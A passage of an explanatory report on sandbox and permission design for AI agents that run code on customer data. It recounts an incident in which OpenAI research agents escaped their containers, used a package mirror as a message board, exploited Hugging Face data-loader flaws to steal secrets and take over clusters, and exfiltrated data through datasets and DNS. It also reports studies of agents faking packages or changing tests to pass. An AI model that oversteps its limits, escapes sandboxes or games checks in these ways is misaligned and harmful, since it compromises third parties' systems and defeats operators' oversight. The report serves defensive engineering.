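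The workers ran ordinary software, with no language model choosing the steps. Both weaknesses were in the data loader, which reads a dataset using settings the uploader supplies.

The first involved HDF5, a scientific data format in which a file can keep part of its contents in other files. A crafted dataset could refer to files on the worker, which then returned their contents as if they were rows of data. This exposed the worker's environment variables, which held secrets and tokens, without running any code. A loader can prevent this by refusing references to outside files.

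The second weakness was a template injection. A template engine fills in blanks in a text, and some engines also evaluate expressions. This one evaluated an expression from the uploaded settings, which let the uploader run code on the worker. The fix is to treat those settings as plain data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the first weakness as a loader that ran remote code. The later timeline corrected this.

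Before the attack, the agents had collected passwords and tokens that people had accidentally published, including 14 for Hugging Face accounts. They had also taken over a code-testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone, and they used it as their base.

At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a worker leaked its secrets, and within half an hour they were on the agents' message board. The first command ran on a worker at 16:07. By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 workers. The agents used the workers' credentials to reach other systems, and within 13 hours they had administrator access to several clusters (groups of servers that run jobs together). They also copied four private code repositories.

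Commands and results travelled through public datasets on Hugging Face's site. An allowlist that included the site would have let them through, just as Claude's sandbox let files through to Anthropic's servers. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation of the public evidence, reports that the agents also sent data out in DNS requests.

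The agents took little customer data considering how far they got into Hugging Face's systems. According to the company, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a similar benchmark. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets.

The workers had the secrets because they needed them for routine work. In 2024, Hugging Face's set-up instructions for this software told operators to supply an access token in an environment variable so that workers could read datasets whose owners restrict access.

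### Both sandboxes against the manifest

The orders job's permission manifest is stricter than either company's set-up on every line that mattered here.

| Manifest line | Orders job | OpenAI's containers | Hugging Face's workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One read-only file | Not a factor in the escape | A dataset could refer to other files on the worker |
| Software | Fixed; install nothing | Packages from the mirror | Uploaded settings could run as code |
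| Output | One empty directory | Agents could leave messages on the mirror for other runs | Code could upload to public datasets |
| Network | None | No direct connection, but the mirror had one | Hugging Face's site, cloud services and the internal network |
| Credentials | None, and no inherited environment variables | One credential shared by many containers | Production secrets in environment variables |

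For Hugging Face, the last two lines would have prevented most of the damage even if both flaws had remained. With no credentials and no other readable files, the first flaw would have exposed little more than the attacker's own dataset and some standard software. With no network, code that got in through the second flaw couldn't have fetched commands, requested cloud credentials or contacted other servers. The code could still have corrupted the Parquet version of the attacker's own dataset.

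A broker can hold the token, download datasets and publish results for the workers, as in the orders job. Each dataset needs a new sandbox, preferably a microVM, because code hidden in one upload could otherwise alter the next user's conversion.

OpenAI's containers are harder to restrict because some of its tasks require packages that nobody can list in advance. A mirror can still be much safer than this one was. Another machine can fill it beforehand, so that it needs no internet connection while agents are using it. Agents who took over such a mirror could not reach the internet through it. Making it read-only would remove the message board, and giving each run its own credential would let responders see which agent had made a request. The rebuilt mirror of 6 July lacked the shared credential but could still reach the internet, and the agents got out within two days.

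Specifying a job's software in advance helps only if the job also checks that it received that software. From 9 July, agents exploited a flaw to put their own container image in the mirror's cache under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran it. A job that requests its image by hash, as the orders container does, would reject the substitute.

A strict manifest can also make a task impossible, and the agents were most likely to cause trouble on tasks they couldn't finish. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, there were 198 (22%) that no model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join the board. So if the orders file doesn't fit within the limits, the executor should end the job and tell the analyst instead of letting the model keep looking for a way around them.

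### What the companies changed

On 20 July, OpenAI required every research container to run in a microVM. It initially denied all outgoing traffic. It also blocked access to the mirror, then removed it from this environment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that some training of models intended for release stopped for two weeks.

The new design controls network access in two separate layers, at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. High-risk jobs are not allowed to reach the internet, even through another service, though some can use stored copies of web pages. For other jobs, OpenAI can allow that service to fetch live pages, case by case. The service is then the same kind of component as the old mirror, so its safety depends on how well the other controls contain it.

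OpenAI also expanded the software that monitors agents' reasoning and actions. Serious alerts now go to staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the June alert did reach people, so the pause rule may matter more than the extra detection.

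Hugging Face closed both routes by which datasets could run code, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the exposed credentials. It also tightened the rules on what may start in its clusters, and serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes, any day of the week. These measures address the known flaws and the stolen secrets, but Hugging Face didn't mention in its July disclosure running the workers without secrets or network access, which would also limit the damage from the next flaw in a file reader.

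### How far the case applies to other agents

OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) also said that the models were less likely to refuse cyber tasks. An internal prototype carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary assistant would attack its surroundings while converting a CSV file.

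OpenAI later tested this and found that running the models with the software and standing instructions of its coding product, Codex, could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. It also found that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run tested. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research set-up.

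GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, took part alongside the prototype with reduced safeguards, and one agent using it ran code on a Hugging Face worker. The attempt in May to get out through the mirror happened during a spreadsheet task that included no instruction to hack anything.

These limits matter less for Hugging Face's side of the case. A person could have uploaded the same files, and the workers would have exposed the same secrets. Any service that converts strangers' files faces this risk, whether or not it uses AI.

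Most of what is known about events inside OpenAI comes from its own report, though CrowdStrike, a security company it hired, helped to check key findings. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also studied the agents' records. They took no payment, but METR (2026) says that OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and that nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. Redwood Research adds that the review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies. The accounts of the May spreadsheet task and the new controls therefore depend mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

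## How much usefulness does each restriction cost?

A sealed sandbox barely limits the original orders job, because everything the script needs is already inside. When the job changes, how much usefulness is lost depends on how much access the sandbox gives. The three designs below all use the hardened container and resource limits described earlier and differ only in network and package access.

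| Design | Data tasks that work | Data tasks that fail | What an attacker who controls the code could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet | Almost any, including those that need live web data or a public package | Those that exceed the limits, or need a login the sandbox doesn't have | The whole orders file, sent to any server, and the use of any credential in the container |
| Allowlist with package installation | Those that need only public packages and listed servers | Those that need an unlisted server | The whole file, if a listed server accepts uploads or passes requests on |
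| Sealed, with preinstalled packages | Conversion, cleaning, analysis and charts of delivered files | Those that need a missing package, remote data or a web page | Less than 4 bits per run through the fixed reply, plus anything hidden in an output file that reaches the attacker |

All three designs still need the verifier to catch wrong values in the Parquet file.

### Four variations of the job

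| Variation | Open internet | Allowlist | Sealed | How to restore the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoding that needs another package | Works | Works | Fails | Add the package to the image |
| File in cloud storage | Works with a storage key | Works with a key, if the list includes the storage server | Fails | The broker delivers the file |
| Schema on a website | Works | Fails unless the list includes the site | Fails | The broker fetches the schema |
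| File ten times larger | Fails | Fails | Fails | Set the limits from the file's size |

Suppose the orders come from an old IBM mainframe that encodes text in code page 1047. Python includes the similar code page 037 but needs an extra package for 1047. The two differ in only a handful of characters, including the square brackets. A model that can't install the package might use 037 instead, which would turn a note reading "[blue]" into "Ýblue¨". The verifier catches this only if it takes the correct encoding from the approved manifest and not from convert.py.

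An engineer can add the missing package to the prepared image at a fixed version. If the job can't wait for an engineer, the sandbox can install the package before it receives any customer data. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training an AI model, describes a sandbox whose network rules change between set-up and the agent's first command. The software waits until it has closed every connection opened under the old rules. In the orders job, the broker would deliver orders.csv only after that point. A harmful package could still alter the output, but it would have no network to send the addresses over.

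The set-up phase doesn't need the public internet either. The system described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) can redirect package requests to an internal mirror or a selected snapshot of a package registry, and it logs each sandbox's requests separately. The mirror needs the precautions that OpenAI's lacked, such as read-only access for agents.

For the file in cloud storage, the broker downloads the data and pushes it into the sandbox, as it does at Pigment. The same approach works for databases. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Agent code execution tool*, the agent runs its queries outside the sandbox. Code inside can read the results but can't query the tables itself.

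In the third variation, the supplier publishes the column types on a web page. The broker can fetch the page from an address in the approved plan before the sandbox starts. Nothing has read the orders yet, so the request can't contain customer data. The broker should refuse addresses on the shop's internal network, or the plan could make it fetch private pages. It should also treat the page as untrusted text. Ordinary software can extract the column names and types, check the types against a fixed list, and discard everything else. If the supplier describes the types in prose, a quarantined model can choose from the same list. The broker also saves the schema, so later changes to the website can't affect a repeat of the job.

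The ten-times-larger file fails in every design because it exceeds the time and disk limits, which don't depend on network access. At the speeds assumed earlier, converting the 20 GB file takes 400 seconds, but the limit is 120. The output needs about 20 GB of disk space, but the limit is 2.5 GB. Memory isn't a problem for the batch script.

The broker has the file's size before the job starts, so the executor can calculate the limits from it. Allowing 60 seconds and 1.25 GB of disk space per gigabyte of input gives the original limits for the 2 GB file, and 20 minutes and 25 GB for the 20 GB file. Capping the input size would stop someone from using this rule to claim an entire server. At one gigabit per second, downloading the 20 GB file and then copying it into the sandbox takes more than five minutes, and the verifier may need half an hour or more to check it.

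### The cost of fresh sandboxes and prepared images

Pigment uses each sandbox only once. In its trial version, a job that needed a new machine waited more than 30 seconds for it, and downloading the sandbox image took another 8 to 12 seconds. For the production version, Blondel and colleagues kept a supply of prewarmed workers, which are placeholder sandboxes that reserve space on machines that already have the image. When a job arrives, the software removes a placeholder within milliseconds and starts the real sandbox in its place, then starts a new placeholder in the background.

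This reduced the average start-up time to between 1 and 2 seconds. *Sandman* (2026), which tests several sandbox services, reports similar times for three systems, with medians of 1.45 to 2.46 seconds when sandboxes were created one at a time. A fourth system restored a smaller sandbox from a saved template in 0.08 seconds.

Pigment pays for its placeholders even when they are idle. It started with a high estimate of how many it would need, then adjusted it based on actual use. For the orders job, prewarming would cut the total time from about 80 seconds to 42. That matters if an analyst is waiting, but a shop that converts its orders overnight has little reason to pay for it.

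Preinstalling packages lets the sandbox block access to the package server, and it also saves time. Sivaraman and colleagues ran 1,535 data-science scripts in fresh sandboxes. Installing and importing each script's packages took an average of 17 seconds. Preparation took about 5 seconds with one large image that already contained nearly all the packages, and 0.8 seconds with their prepared memory snapshots. An image is slower the first time a machine uses it. In another test, downloading an uncached image with three large libraries and getting it ready took 17.4 seconds.

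Choosing which packages to include is harder. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, the agent imported new packages after its first turn, so a package list based on the first script would often be incomplete. A large image avoids most of these gaps but contains more code that someone could have compromised. The conversion tool can use a small image with only PyArrow, while an agent that answers open-ended questions needs a larger one.

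### Effects on task success

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of network or package access by giving the same agents the same data tasks with and without it. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) compares models that have an internet-connected sandbox with models that answer directly. Strong models did better with the sandbox, by up to 15.5% in mathematics. But the sandbox also let them run code and store files, so the comparison doesn't show how much internet access contributed.

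Such a study is difficult because agents with internet access can look up the answers. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that update software documentation. In an earlier version of the test, 31% of runs found the original code change behind the task, even though the researchers had disguised the project's identity.

The final version blocked the internet. Of 683 unsuccessful runs, 73 ran into a blocked network request, but only 10 needed outside evidence. This suggests that agents often try to use the network when they don't need it. The figure of 10 probably understates how often documentation work needs the internet, because Liu and colleagues excluded tasks that depended on information from elsewhere.

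Two collections of computer tasks suggest that most office work can be done offline. *SQBench* (Sun, 2026) switched the network off for 196 of its 220 work tasks. For *cua-speedrun* (2026), three reviewers examined 369 desktop tasks and agreed that 295 didn't require a live public service. The 295 include tasks that only needed fixed files downloaded during set-up, which a broker could deliver. But researchers chose both sets of tasks for tests, and real users may ask for current information more often.

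Missing packages seem to cause few failures in data analysis. *NS-Copilot* (2026), a paper on an agent for analysing neuroscience data, reports 25 failures in 325 script runs. The sandbox had refused a library in 8 of those failures, or 2.5% of all runs. Al Awad and colleagues' agent failed one of 48 tasks for the same reason. NS-Copilot's failures produced explicit errors, so an operator could see which libraries to add.

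Restrictions reduce usefulness much more when they don't fit the job. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tested a system that checks the system calls of agents that fix software. It decides common cases by fixed rules and refers the rest to a model. When Joos and Pradel removed the model and refused everything the rules didn't allow, the share of the 340 attacks that succeeded fell from 10.6% to zero. But the share of tasks completed also fell, from 73% to 8%, mainly because the rules didn't let the agent write to the project it was fixing. An orders manifest without an output directory would likewise prevent the conversion from writing its output. Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for tasks with a known pattern, and the conversion is such a task.

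*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports a smaller mismatch. Adding an operating-system sandbox to a policy gate reduced the success rate of attempts to get around the rules from 30.8% to 7.7%, but the sandbox also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). Jing traced these refusals to one inconsistency between the gate's and the sandbox's lists of places where the agent could write. In the orders job, software can avoid this by generating both the gate's rules and the container's options from the same manifest.

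### Permissions that follow the risk

With tiered permissions, a team can set each step's isolation level according to what that step could damage or leak, instead of using one design for every job.

| Tier | Step | Isolation | Who allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fixed conversion tool on a delivered file | Hardened container, no network | Software, automatically |
| 2 | Code written by a model, on a delivered file | gVisor or a microVM, no network | Software, within an approved manifest |
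| 3 | The same, with a new package | As in tier 2, with installation before the data arrives | An engineer or a list of approved packages |
| 4 | Code that must contact an outside service while it can read customer data | MicroVM, one listed server, credential kept outside | A named person, for one run |

Ordinary software should work out the tier from the manifest. If the planner chose it, an attacker who influenced the planner could choose a weaker tier.

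*SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable skills for agents, asks whether each skill, each session or each level of trust should have its own sandbox. A sandbox shared by a whole session starts only once, but it needs every permission any step needs. In Wang and Zheng's example, an installation step needs the network and permission to write packages, but the test step that follows should keep neither. Separate sandboxes for each step suit the orders job because prewarming keeps each start to a second or two.

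Somebody still has to write a manifest for each new kind of job. In *ClawGuard* (2026), a model drafts rules for network addresses, files and commands, using only the agent's standing instructions and the user's request. The rules queue any action the task doesn't clearly need, and the user decides whether to allow it. This could save an engineer some work, but the drafted rules may still allow more than the job needs. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest giving each agent a role that limits what it may do in any task. A conversion agent's role could, for instance, rule out sending email.

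### How a failed step should ask for more access

When a step lacks something it needs, the agent should stop and request it, but agents often invent a substitute. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, gave agents software projects that needed a package the agents had no legitimate way to obtain. The only ways to pass the tests were to write a fake package or change the tests. In a simple agent that Matter built, two models cheated in all 16 of their runs. Giving them a tool for reporting problems made no difference because neither used it.

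Both models stopped cheating when Matter combined three measures: instructions that explicitly prohibited substitutes, a reporting tool for the agent, and software that ended the run once it accepted a report. Each model had only 16 runs, so a low rate of cheating could remain, and the experiment doesn't show how much ending the run contributed.

The same measures worked less well in two existing agents. In one, they worked only after Matter made the report an ordinary tool call instead of a text command. The other also needed new instructions that put less emphasis on passing the tests. An orders planner told to produce a Parquet file whatever happens might likewise use the wrong code page instead of reporting that the right one is missing.

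A request for the mainframe encoding could look like this:

```json
{
  "job": 42,
  "permission": "install_package",
  "package": "ebcdic",
  "reason": "encoding_not_supported",
  "valid_for": "one_run"
}
```

The request names one permission, so the reviewer doesn't have to judge a general request for internet access. The package name must match an entry in the operator's catalogue, which supplies the approved version and hash. The reason comes from a fixed list, because free text could include persuasive wording from a customer's note. After approval, the executor starts a new sandbox with the added package and carries over no code from the failed run.

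Jing's system shows why the approval must cover only one run. An earlier version blocked only 77.8% of an agent's attempts to reuse old approvals. After Jing made each approval valid only once, the system blocked every attempt. Requests that nobody answers expire and count as refused.

The record should show who allowed what, for which job and when. *Safe execution and isolation*, documentation for the Sema4.ai agent platform, describes a similar record of every change to network access, including the person responsible. But on that platform an administrator grants access to a whole project, so later jobs receive it too. A log can also lose entries when several programs write to it at once. Jing's log lost 9.66% of its entries with two programs and 31.32% with eight. Making the programs take turns fixed this, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

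Refusals should be quick and clear. The network proxy in *Avalon-M1* immediately returns an error with a reason, so a program doesn't wait for a connection that will never open. The proxy also has a mode that logs what it would refuse without blocking anything. An engineer could run a new job in this mode to find out what network access it needs, using invented orders rather than real ones because the mode leaves the network open.

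### Sealed by default?

The argument for sealed defaults is that a wrongful refusal is easier to repair than a leak. If the sandbox refuses a package that the job needs, the analyst gets the file late, but nobody can undo the leak once an attacker has copied the customers' addresses. A sealed sandbox can also be useful from the start. The first version of Pigment's agent gave its code no network access and only a few thousand rows of data, and this covered most uses.

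The argument against a restriction is that people may switch it off if it gets in their way. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes researchers who wanted to keep agents off the internet during a test but still let them install packages. Full isolation would have prevented installation, so they turned off the web-search tools and told the agents not to use the internet. They acknowledge that blocking the network at the sandbox would have been more robust.

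Products can make the broad exception easy to choose. Snowflake asks for approval by default before a tool changes anything, but one setting, `always_allow`, removes these prompts. Snowflake recommends it only for trusted, automated work. Its option for adding libraries gives the sandbox access to every package on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. An analyst who gets a refusal every morning may well choose such a setting, just as many Claude Code users allowed any Python command. No study appears to have measured how many people turn off a sandbox after repeated refusals.

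Sealed defaults are still the better choice for customer data if a narrow exception is easier to get than a broad one. An analyst should be able to request one package in a minute, but opening the network should require an administrator. The shop can also count the requests and add frequently requested packages to the image.
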